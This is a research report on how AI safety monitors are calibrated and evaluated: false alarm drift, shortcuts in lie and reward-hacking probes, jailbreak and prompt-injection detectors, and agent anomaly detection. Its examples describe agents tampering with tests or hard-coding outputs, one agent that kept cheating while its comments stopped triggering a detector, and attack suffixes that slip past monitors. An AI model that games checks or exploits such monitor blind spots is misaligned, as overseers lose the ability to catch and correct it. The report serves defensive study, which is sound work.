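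A developer who wants to limit the true false alarm rate, not just its average, can set a stricter threshold. With 200 runs, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. The average rate is then 2.5%, and the monitor misses more anomalies.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, who build monitors from safe data alone, use a cruder limit. With m calibration cases and a target rate q, the true rate is at most

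q + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) )

with probability 1 − δ. For 200 cases and 95% confidence, this adds 9.6 points to a 5% target, which makes it nearly useless at that size. They also note that controlling false alarms does not by itself limit misses. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet a 5% target perfectly well, and it would detect 5% of anomalies.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the share of attacks detected, even when normal traffic stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a simple protocol for studying detection, which sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on benign prompts and then changes the attacks without changing the threshold.

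### When normal traffic changes

The most thorough test of whether thresholds carry over to new traffic is in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), which studies the detection of jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce content it would otherwise refuse. The paper tests four detectors that read a model's internal state, on four open chat models and twelve families of attack. It also includes a baseline detector that measures only how improbable the prompt's text is.

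The main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. It records how the two kinds are interleaved among the prompt's nearest neighbours and gives a high score to patterns that are unusual for benign prompts. The other three detectors are GradSafe, which compares gradients, HiddenDetect, which analyses hidden states, and a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts.

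The researchers set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On Llama 2, MTK's false alarm rate on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. On 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote, MTK's rate was 11.6% to 27.2% depending on the model. Because the calibration set was small, chance alone could have produced a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that.

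On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations had false alarm rates above 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught only 3.7% of attacks on average at that threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the false alarms. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so mislabelled attacks were not the cause. The size of the calibration set was not the cause either, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than with the Dolly threshold. For MTK and the probe, part of the reason may be that Dolly also supplied some of the benign reference prompts. The calibration prompts were different, but they came from a source that the detectors already treated as normal, so they scored low and made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

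Calibrating on real users' prompts helps, but the false alarm rate can still change from one group of users to another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, calibrated seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts, a sample large enough to keep the sampling error to about 0.1 percentage points. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real conversations. The two pools differ in language, with English making up 46% of the WildChat prompts and 79% of the LMSYS prompts.

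Keeping false alarms to 1% on the LMSYS prompts required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. The stricter thresholds also missed more harmful requests. Karne tested the monitors on 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. One monitor, Qwen3Guard, missed 245 of them at the WildChat threshold and 330 at the LMSYS threshold. A linear probe missed 270 at the WildChat threshold and 326 at the LMSYS threshold.

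Some scores are also too coarse for a precise threshold. Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard, another of Karne's monitors, cluster so close to 1 that the threshold for 1% false alarms is within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then determines some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests changed verdict between runs.

The false alarm rate can change by much more than a factor of two or three. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested monitors for models that process both images and text. Thresholds set for 5% false alarms on one dataset gave rates of up to 79% for one model and 67% for another on a different dataset. Thresholds reset on the second dataset's benign cases met the 5% target every time, but the researchers evaluated them on those same cases. As they acknowledge, this result doesn't guarantee a rate on future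 cases.

A threshold can fail while the monitor still ranks cases well. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects triggered backdoors by measuring how often a model accepts tokens proposed by a draft model. The normal acceptance rate is higher for structured tasks such as code than for open-ended summaries, so no single threshold suits both. The average rate for triggered prompts was still far below the normal range in all four domains tested, and the AUC was 0.874 in the hardest domain. *SpecGuard* recommends keeping the detector and recalibrating it on representative traffic from wherever it will run.

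### What is left after recalibration

Following that advice corrects the false alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated each detector on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested it on 500 others. The table gives the results for MTK, with AUCs and detection rates averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | False alarms, recalibrated | AUC | Detection, 5% target | Detection, 1% target |
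|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK detected 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2, averaged over families. After recalibration, it detected 57.0%. Reporting only the first rate alongside a nominal 5% false alarm rate would make the monitor look far better than it was.

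At a 1% target false alarm rate, the highest average detection rate for any of the four internal detectors on any model was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama 3. That probe had a mean AUC of 0.938, while MTK had a higher AUC on the same model but detected less than half as much. With 500 test prompts, a 1% false alarm rate is only five false alarms, so the comparison is rough. On Vicuna, MTK had a detection rate of 36.9%, but its false alarm rate was 2.0%, twice the target.

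Averages also hide families that a detector misses almost completely. One family, SAA, puts a harmful request into a template and appends a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA but detected only 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% target. Under the equal-variance model from earlier, a monitor with that AUC would have detected about 55% at the same false alarm rate.

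Tightly bunched scores can produce this result. Suppose all the attack prompts get nearly the same score, which is higher than the scores of 92% of normal prompts. The AUC is then 0.92, but the monitor detects no attacks at false alarm rates below 8% and all of them at higher rates. Something like this happened on Llama 2, where detection of SAA jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

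The original SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, which might have explained the bunching, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 prompts with different requests. On Llama 3, MTK still detected only 0.7% of them with the suffix, compared with 96.9% without it. The suffix had this effect although nobody had designed it to fool MTK. The simple baseline, which looks for improbable text, caught every original SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% target.

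At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model detected less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family, despite an AUC of 0.85 or more on that family. Nine still did when SAA was excluded, and in eight of those the family was Zulu (harmful requests translated into that language).

The choice of reference prompts matters too. When the researchers redrew MTK's reference prompts at random and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral varied from 0% to 100%. Replacing 200 of the malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA raised detection of SAA on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer can improve detection of a known attack this way but has to retest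 everything else afterwards.

MTK's public release fixes a random seed for each model, which determines the reference prompts, the sample of attacks and the random parts of the scoring procedure. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the evaluation with other seeds and ranked the results by mean AUC. The released seed came first of 50 on Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second on Llama 2. They write, "We do not infer why these seeds were selected", and recommend reporting results over several draws. Someone who builds MTK with a fresh seed should expect a somewhat lower AUC than the released seed gives.

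These percentages may not carry over to current systems. The four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the detectors are adaptations of the original code, so the results do not rank the methods. The attacks came from published work and were not designed to evade the detectors.

### No alerts in calibration, 69 on new templates

The same problem arises with agents, because their normal work varies with the task. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents. It measures how much an agent's reply overlaps with the records the agent retrieved, on the theory that an infected reply copies the instruction that infected it. DonkeyRail had an AUC of 0.998 on its original test set.

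In Xiao's experiment, agents handled emails, and one stored record contained a planted instruction to do a small sum and pass the instruction on. A reply counted as infectious if the next two agents both did the sum with new numbers. The same model wrote the normal replies, 192 for calibration and 192 for testing. Their tasks were split equally among plain acknowledgements, paraphrases, quotations and reusing a template.

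The threshold was just above the fourth-highest calibration score, which allows at most three alerts on the calibration data. There were none for either model, because the top four scores were tied. The test replies used new request templates and new record formats. On these, the same rule produced 15 alerts among 192 replies (7.8%) for GPT-6 Luna and 69 among 192 (35.9%) for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates, so they may not be independent. If they were, zero alerts would put the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate at 1.5%, far below both test results. If all the replies from one template always raised an alert together or not at all, the upper limit would be about 12%. Luna's 7.8% could then be due to chance, but Sol's 35.9% could not.

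At the stricter, calibrated threshold, the classifier also missed nearly all of the infectious replies. It caught one of Luna's 19, down from 11 at its default threshold, where it had raised 70 false alarms among the 192 test replies. Sol produced no infectious replies, so it has no detection rate.

Xiao changed the templates and the record formats together, so the experiment cannot show which change made the threshold fail. In an earlier run where calibration and test cases shared templates, the calibrated threshold gave no false alarms on the test replies, but it also missed all 13 infectious ones. Half of the normal tasks explicitly asked for copying, which makes false alarms more likely from a detector of copied text, so false alarm rates would be lower in an office where agents rarely quote anything.

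Xiao found a more basic error in the classifier's published results. For 21 versions of the classifier, the code had interpolated between neighbouring points on the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate instead of counting the alarms at the stated threshold. Counting them directly changed the false alarm rate of 19 versions. For one version it fell from 50% to 1.5%, so the error sometimes made the classifier look worse than it was.

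### Where simple calibration works

Developers don't necessarily need a more complicated way to set thresholds. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) argues for calibrating a single threshold on labelled examples and applying it to every step of a model's output. The paper compares this method with the e-valuator, a sequential statistical test that has to learn the distribution of scores at each step.

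Their simpler version accepts the most sensitive threshold for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R is the false alarm rate on n safe calibration outputs and ε is the target. With 200 safe outputs and a 5% target, this allows nine false alarms in calibration, the same as putting the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A second version replaces R with an upper confidence limit, so that the true rate stays within the target for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets.

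An output counts as one false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, so the guarantee covers whole outputs of any length.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematical solutions by two models and on two collections of harmful exchanges. Its false alarm rate stayed within the target throughout, but one version of the e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on one of the models. The e-valuators often detected more wrong solutions on the mathematics problems, but the single threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution.

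The threshold could not make up for a weak score. With scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps, the monitor detected over 90% of wrong solutions at a false alarm rate of about 30%. It detected around half when the score was the answering model's own confidence, which takes no extra computation.

The method needs a score that is informative about safety and labelled calibration cases that nobody used to build the monitor. Those cases must also be exchangeable with the ones the monitor will score. In these experiments they were exchangeable by design, because the calibration and test cases came from the same datasets. The results show that the method works on new cases of the same kind. They don't conflict with the results of Tehabsim and colleagues, who deliberately broke exchangeability.

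With labelled unsafe cases, the same procedure can control misses instead of false alarms. That guarantee depends on future unsafe cases resembling past ones, which is hard to count on when attackers are inventing new methods.

### From false alarms to precision

A monitor that holds its false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because normal cases vastly outnumber anomalous ones. If π is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

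precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

If 0.1% of 100,000 runs are anomalous, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 95 of the 100 anomalous runs and also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal runs. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are true, so its precision is about 9%.

The table shows the precision of a monitor with 95% detection at several base rates and false alarm rates.

| Base rate | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
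|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 9% | 2% |

Test sets often contain equal numbers of normal and anomalous runs, as in the first row, so the reported precision, including for detectors of hijacked agents, is a poor estimate of precision in actual use.

When anomalies are rare, precision is almost inversely proportional to the false alarm rate. If 0.1% of runs are anomalous and the false alarm rate drifts from 1% to 5%, the share of alarms that are true falls from about one in 11 to one in 54. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%. Confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 3,150 independent normal runs without a false alarm, far more than most studies of agent monitors include.

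Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. It would be too low for a monitor that automatically blocks runs, because ten or eleven legitimate users would lose their work for each real problem caught. If an alarm only sends the run to a human reader, the same monitor is useful, because the reader sees 1,094 runs instead of 100,000 and still finds 95 of the 100 anomalous ones.

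A second automatic check that confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones would also raise precision to about 90%, and the two checks together would still catch 85 or 86 of the original 100 anomalies. This assumes that the second check is no more likely than usual to be wrong on runs that the first one misjudged. But two monitors that respond to the same features will probably share many mistakes.

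Because anomalies are rare, an operator can watch for a drifting threshold without labelling any runs, by tracking the share that the monitor flags. In the example, the monitor should flag about 1.1% of all runs. If it starts flagging 5%, either the normal traffic has changed or there has been a burst of anomalies, and reading a sample of the alarms should show which. Tracking this share would barely help an operator notice missed anomalies, though, because it would fall only from 1.09% to 1.00% if the monitor stopped catching anomalies altogether.

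## Whether the monitor separates the behaviour or something that goes with it

A monitor can rank cases almost perfectly and keep its false alarm rate steady while detecting something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Suppose researchers collect honest answers under the system prompt (the instruction given before a conversation) "You are a helpful assistant", and dishonest answers under one that tells the model to deceive. A monitor that detects only which prompt was used would have an AUC of 1, whatever the answers contained. The prompt is a shortcut because it separates the classes in this dataset but isn't the behaviour of interest. Run length, names, writing style and data source can also be shortcuts.

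Held-out runs from the same environment can't reveal the problem, because the prompt and the label go together there too. Ten thousand new runs would only narrow the confidence interval around an AUC of 1. Nested cross-validation and permutation tests would confirm that the signal is real without showing that it comes from the prompt. If the model later deceives users under an ordinary prompt, honest and dishonest runs will share that prompt and the monitor's AUC will be 0.5.

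*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets on reward hacking, in which a model satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task. The paper does not rely on random splits of a single dataset, because a detector tested on such a split can exploit recurring task templates, formatting conventions and how the labels were produced.

### Rules that ignore what the agent did

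The easiest check is to see how well a rule works if it doesn't take the behaviour into account. On the customer-service runs where Naagarajan and Streif's activation monitor had an AUC of 0.787, step count alone gave 0.716 and transcript length alone gave 0.640.

The figure for length also combines two kinds of task that gave different results. On airline tasks, failing agents worked for longer before giving up, and length had an AUC of 0.740. On retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the AUC was 0.456. A monitor that relied on length would therefore look useful only on the airline tasks.

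Naagarajan and Streif tested how much of their monitor's result came from transcript length by regressing its scores on the logarithm of length and recalculating the AUC from the residuals. The AUC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so the monitor does more than measure length, but over a third of its advantage over guessing disappeared. The adjustment may be too harsh. If a run is short because the agent gave up, removing the effect of length also removes some evidence of failure.

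However, the adjustment was for transcript length, not step count, which was the stronger baseline. Step count matters because the monitor scores a run by its most unusual step. The monitor's lead over step count is 0.071, about half its lead over transcript length.

The monitor did worse on failures that left no surface sign. After dropping every run with a tool error, Naagarajan and Streif had 73 failures and 62 successes from two collections of runs. The AUC on these was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), which they call "the honest headline" for such failures.

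They also found a shortcut in a monitor that compares the text of a run with the text of trusted runs. Its AUC depended on which language model played the customer in the experiments. It was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did. The activation monitor's AUC stayed about the same, at 0.781 with GPT-4o and 0.810 with the local model.

Baselines matter even more when a monitor has to name the step at which a run went wrong. On three sets of failed runs, the activation monitor named the right step 31%, 53% and 12% of the time, while a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, respectively. Without that comparison, 53% would look respectable for a hard task.

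The last-step rule does well because in most of these failures the agent stops, and the label is placed by convention where it gave up, which is near the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed one model's runs to find real turning points, meaning the earliest action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On failures with a turning point that replay could confirm, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

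### Honest and false answers under one prompt

Matched pairs are a stricter check. Each pair has one normal and one anomalous case that are as similar as possible apart from the behaviour, so that a shortcut has the same value in both.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect lies this way in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three open models. For each question, a model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician or a wizard from the Harry Potter books. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was filmed on a set, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it.

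In this form, the system prompt predicts the label perfectly, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a role prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same role prompt and scored them again. The table shows the AUC of five probes before and after the change, averaged over 15 roles.

| Probe | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
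|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 → 0.328 | 0.962 → 0.595 | 1.000 → 0.171 |
| Honesty direction | 0.921 → 0.824 | 0.982 → 0.201 | 0.931 → 0.547 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 → 0.325 | 0.178 → 0.116 | 0.632 → 0.916 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 → 0.901 | 0.885 → 0.934 | 0.905 → 0.955 |
| The researchers' own | 0.980 → 0.976 | 0.945 → 0.900 | 0.964 → 0.988 |

The first probe reads the model's activations as it replies to "Did you lie?", a question that follows each answer. Its training data came from system prompts that instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. The honesty direction likewise comes from statements that follow an instruction to be honest or untruthful. The third probe uses the question from Anthropic's backdoor study, and its results vary too much between models to be very informative.

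The DolusChat probe was the most robust of the earlier probes. Its training data contain an honest and a dishonest reply to each prompt, so the prompt alone could not predict the label. Its robustness is good evidence for using matched pairs in training as well as testing, although the probes also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data.

The probe's AUC of 0.171 is further from 0.5 than most of the failures in this report, but it is below 0.5. With its sign flipped, the probe would score 0.829, so it still responded to something that differed between true and false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest this may have been how probable the model found the answer, or whether the answer followed instructions. Under the original prompts, true answers were usually more probable than false ones and did not go against any instruction. After a role prompt, the false answer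 was more probable and followed the instruction. The shared prompt therefore removes one shortcut and reverses two others, which makes it a harder test than removing the cue alone.

Another possible explanation is that probes fail on any answer the model did not write under the given prompt. To test this, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead. On Llama, the "Did you lie?" probe then had an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the role prompts, so inserting answers does not by itself make the probe fail.

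Their own probe never fell below 0.900 in these averages, but it did worse on some individual roles, such as the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3, where its AUC was 0.693. The researchers designed the probe after seeing how the earlier ones failed, so these data are not strictly held-out for it.

People could also disagree about what counts as a lie here. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role. A probe that follows the wizard's beliefs is wrong by that definition, but someone who regards playing a part as honest might not consider it wrong.

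Researchers don't have to construct the pairs when the same instruction produces both deceptive and non-deceptive answers. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), Asad, Obadinma and colleagues ask models how likely their own answers are to be true, and treat a low figure as a sign of deception. Some of their scenarios put the model under pressure without requesting a falsehood, and both kinds of answer follow the same neutral instruction, so a monitor can't use the instruction to tell them apart. The best AUC was 0.89 in these scenarios and 0.99 when the prompt asked for a false answer. Part of the gap may be a real difference in confidence, since a model might report more doubt about a lie it was told to tell.

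### How pooling inflates an AUC

Many datasets cannot be rearranged into pairs, but evaluators can usually score the monitor within strata, groups of cases that share a potential shortcut.

Suppose coding runs come from two problems, and the model cheats in 80 of 100 runs on the first and 20 of 100 on the second. A monitor that detects only which problem a run comes from gives every run on the first a score of 1 and every run on the second a score of 0. Within each problem all scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. When the runs are pooled, the cheating run scores higher than the honest one in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and the two tie in another 32%. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUC is 0.80. If the cheating rates were 95% and 5%, it would be 0.95.

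Pooling problems can also inflate the AUC of a monitor that has some ability to detect the behaviour. If the monitor had an AUC of 0.75 within each problem but still scored every run on the first problem above every run on the second, the pooled AUC would be 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.88.

To avoid this, researchers can calculate an AUC for each problem or source and average the results. Quan and colleagues did so for six of their datasets. Their best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had a pooled AUC of 0.962 and an average of 0.943. GPT-5 Nano's pooled AUC was lower than its average, at 0.817 compared with 0.857. Pooling can lower an AUC when a monitor generally gives higher scores to one source for reasons unrelated to the label.

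*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences. It used 173,561 runs in which the open model Qwen3-8B had up to three attempts at a programming problem. In one environment the model could edit the test file used to check its work, and in the other it could edit only its solution. A language model labelled a run as cheating if, for example, the agent had tampered with the tests or hard-coded the expected outputs. Of the 315 problems in the test set, 239 had both cheating and other runs and could be scored separately.

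| Monitor | Pooled AUC | AUC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge the run | 0.922 | 0.785 |
| 15 features of edits to the tests | 0.665 | 0.816 |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| Trained detector that rereads the final files | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The prompted monitor lost the most, while the trained detector was unaffected. That detector needs an extra pass through the model, but a version that combines activations from the original run with features of the files does not, and it had an AUC of 0.997 within problems.

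Part of the prompted monitor's fall from 0.922 to 0.785 comes from weighting the two environments differently, rather than from the monitor recognising problems. Its within-problem AUC was 0.995 when the tests were read-only and 0.672 when the agent could edit them. The read-only environment supplied 69% of the cheating runs, so it dominates the pooled AUC of 0.922, but it supplied only 84 of the 239 problems in the within-problem average of 0.785.

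A similar effect explains the second row of the table. Features of test edits carry no information if the agent can't edit the tests. The AUC within problems was 0.988 in one environment and exactly 0.5 in the other.

The third row shows that a strong surface baseline does not always indicate a shortcut. In the environment with editable tests, 98.2% of cheating runs changed the tests. That change usually is the cheating, so a detector that looks for it is looking for the relevant behaviour. The high AUC mainly shows that the cheating is easy to detect for anyone who can read the files, and that activations add little. The baseline's score may also be somewhat inflated, because the language model that assigned the labels saw an automatic comparison of the old and new tests.

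Scoring within problems measures only how well the monitor ranks the runs on each problem, so a monitor can score well even if every problem would need a different threshold. A developer who has to choose one threshold for all problems also needs to know the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate on the pooled data.

### Whether an agent was attacked or acted unsafely

When an attacker plants an instruction in an email or calendar entry, the agent that reads it may or may not obey. A monitor tested on attacked and ordinary runs can separate them by detecting the planted text, without detecting whether the agent obeyed it.

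Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, measured exposure to an attack separately from the unsafe action that may follow. The main experiment used office tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. It had 280 cases: 40 with no attack, 99 in which the agent was attacked but its next action was safe, and 141 in which it called a tool the attacker wanted it to call. Each case had three steps, and any unsafe action came at the third.

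Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, with the 141 unsafe cases in one class and everything else in the other. The probe raised an alarm in all 141 unsafe cases, far enough before the action to be useful. But it also raised an alarm in all 99 attacked cases where the agent behaved safely, and in 18 of the 40 cases without an attack. Its AUC was 1.000 for detecting attacks and 0.672 for predicting which attacked agents would obey.

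Sinha then trained new probes only on attacked cases, so that they could not improve their scores by detecting whether an attack was present. The score for the same type of probe rose from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic regression on the activations reached 0.853. The activations therefore contain information about what the agent will do, which the first comparison did not show.

The text contained the same information, since a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt had an AUC of 0.855. When no user task appeared in both training and test data, the logistic probe had an average AUC of 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. A study that reported only the probe's results might have attributed them to something specific to the model's internal states, when the transcript contained the same information.

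Asking the model directly worked much less well. The model recognised attacks almost perfectly, but its forecasts of whether it would comply had an AUC of 0.615.

Probes trained on the usual comparison learned different things on different models, in ways that could not have been predicted from the Qwen result. On Mistral-7B, the probe predicted unsafe actions fairly well (AUC 0.835) but usually ranked attacked-but-safe cases below ordinary ones (AUC 0.282 for detecting attacks). On OLMo-2-7B, it did reasonably well at both, with AUCs of 0.785 for unsafe actions and 0.957 for attacks. Training on attacked cases alone gave AUCs for predicting unsafe actions of 0.896 on Mistral-7B and 0.912 on OLMo-2-7B.

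Testing in a new environment doesn't necessarily expose this kind of shortcut. In an earlier experiment, Sinha trained a probe to separate attacked from ordinary cases on the office tasks and tested it on tasks in the messaging application Slack, where its AUC was 1.000. Planted text marks the attacked cases in both settings, so the shortcut also worked on the Slack tasks.

A detector of attacks can still be useful, for instance to trigger a more careful check. But if an agent resists 95% of attacks, only one in 20 alarms from a perfect attack detector will come before an unsafe action. A developer who plans to stop the agent at every alarm needs to know whether the monitor detects attacks or unsafe actions.

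### Breaking the link between cue and label

Removing a cue shows whether a monitor needs it, while reversing the cue so that it points to the wrong label shows how much the monitor relies on it over the behaviour when the two conflict.

Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets of this kind for their lie detectors:

- **Probability.** The model sees a series of questions in which wrong answers earn points. A wrong answer to the next question then becomes more probable than the right one.
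- **A character's belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

The probes did worst on the obedience test. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranks answers the wrong way round on several of the other tests. DolusChat had done well with the shared prompt but scored 0.032 here, because its matched pairs had removed one shortcut and left another in place.

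The researchers trained their own probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. They added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, such as an instruction to always say "No" when the truth is "Yes". The training data include both answers, correctly labelled, so the obedient and more probable answer is labelled false. On Llama, adding these questions raised the AUC on the obedience test from 0.105 to 1.000 and the AUC under a shared role prompt from 0.885 to 0.976.

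The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because the training data target exactly that cue. The improvement on the role-play data is more informative. Still, passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that a monitor detects the behaviour itself. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test but fell to 0.171 under a shared prompt. It must have relied on some other cue, which nobody has identified yet.

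Labels can also create a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues compared two definitions of cheating on the problems with editable tests. The first counts any attempt, while the second counts only attempts that succeed, meaning that the agent's code passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. An agent that deletes one test but still fails another visible test has cheated only under the first definition.

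Seven detectors trained on successful cheating had AUCs of 0.737 to 0.987 for detecting it. For detecting attempts, their AUCs were 0.133 to 0.650, and six of the seven were below 0.5. Their negative examples had included failed attempts, so the detectors had learned to give such attempts low scores. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same detectors on attempts, the AUCs for attempts were 0.946 to 0.998. The detectors trained on successful cheating would therefore be a poor choice for a developer who wants to know whether an agent is trying to cheat.

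They also checked whether the detectors depended on the wording of the prompt, which had told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". In the read-only environment, they removed that phrase and the explicit permission to hard-code answers. Cheating fell from 22% of runs to 0.9%, or 37 runs. Six detectors still had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 without retraining, so they had not simply learned to recognise runs with permission to cheat. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 37 cases, from ten problems.

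A cue can also stop predicting the label during training. When Jiang and colleagues used a word-frequency detector to penalise cheating in reinforcement learning, its AUC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent still cheated, but most of its cheating solutions no longer contained comments, whose wording the detector had apparently relied on. An activation detector not used in the training flagged 96% of the same solutions.

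### A task that one name could solve

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built its early tests of anomaly detection around a single cue, the name in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), its researchers trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. The models answered normally when the name was Alice. A detector given the models' internal states on Alice prompts then had to flag the Bob prompts.

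The first AUCs were between 0.95 and 0.99. The name "Bob" and the errors always came together in this design, which was chosen to produce a model that switched cleanly between two ways of answering. A search for the word "Bob" would therefore have scored 1, and the AUC alone can't show whether the detector picked up the name or the errors.

EleutherAI later tested detectors and got sharply different results on quirky models built from two different base models. This complicates the simplest explanation, that the detectors responded only to the name. The name is equally visible in the text for both models, so such detectors should have done about equally well on each. More likely, the results depended on how strongly the name affected each model's activations after training. Anthropic's researchers had a similar concern about their backdoor probes.

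Two further controls would help separate the name from the behaviour. The first runs the detector on the base model, before the quirky training, when "Bob" has no special effect. The second uses new names, such as "Carol", that trigger no errors. If the detector flags a prompt from Carol as readily as one from Bob, it is probably reacting to an unfamiliar name.

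## What happens on new tasks, tools, environments and models

Testing a monitor on data from another source can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to control for, since a feature that marks the anomalous cases in one benchmark may be unrelated to anomalies in another. Few studies of agent monitors include such a test. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or malfunctioning agents and found that six had no test on a second benchmark or source and five had only a partial one. One of the partial tests used outside data with anomalies but no normal runs, so it could not measure the false alarm rate.

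The test sets were also unlike ordinary traffic. In those with both normal and anomalous cases, anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four of the eleven evaluations reported an AUC or another measure that needs no threshold. Abbasi and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, so they may have missed better evaluations.

They then ran the missing tests on their own detectors. The training data came from AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in five domains (email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine). Each domain has its own tools, for a total of 103.

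### Why unseen tools reverse the ranking of detectors

New tasks alone made little difference in AgentDrift. When the test runs came from tasks outside the training data, the AUC of a logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour rose by 0.023, and the AUC of a small neural network that reads the sequence of tools fell by 0.020. Both changes are within sampling error. Zavrak's detector did much worse on new tasks, probably because it had recognised tasks by their tools. A detector can't do that in AgentDrift, where all tasks in a domain share one set of tools.

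The researchers tested the effect of new tools by hiding tool names from the detectors at test time and leaving the runs otherwise unchanged. The table compares the two extremes. The false alarm rates are for thresholds set on the training data.

| Detector | AUC, all tools known | AUC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
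| Behaviour features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Tool sequence, trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

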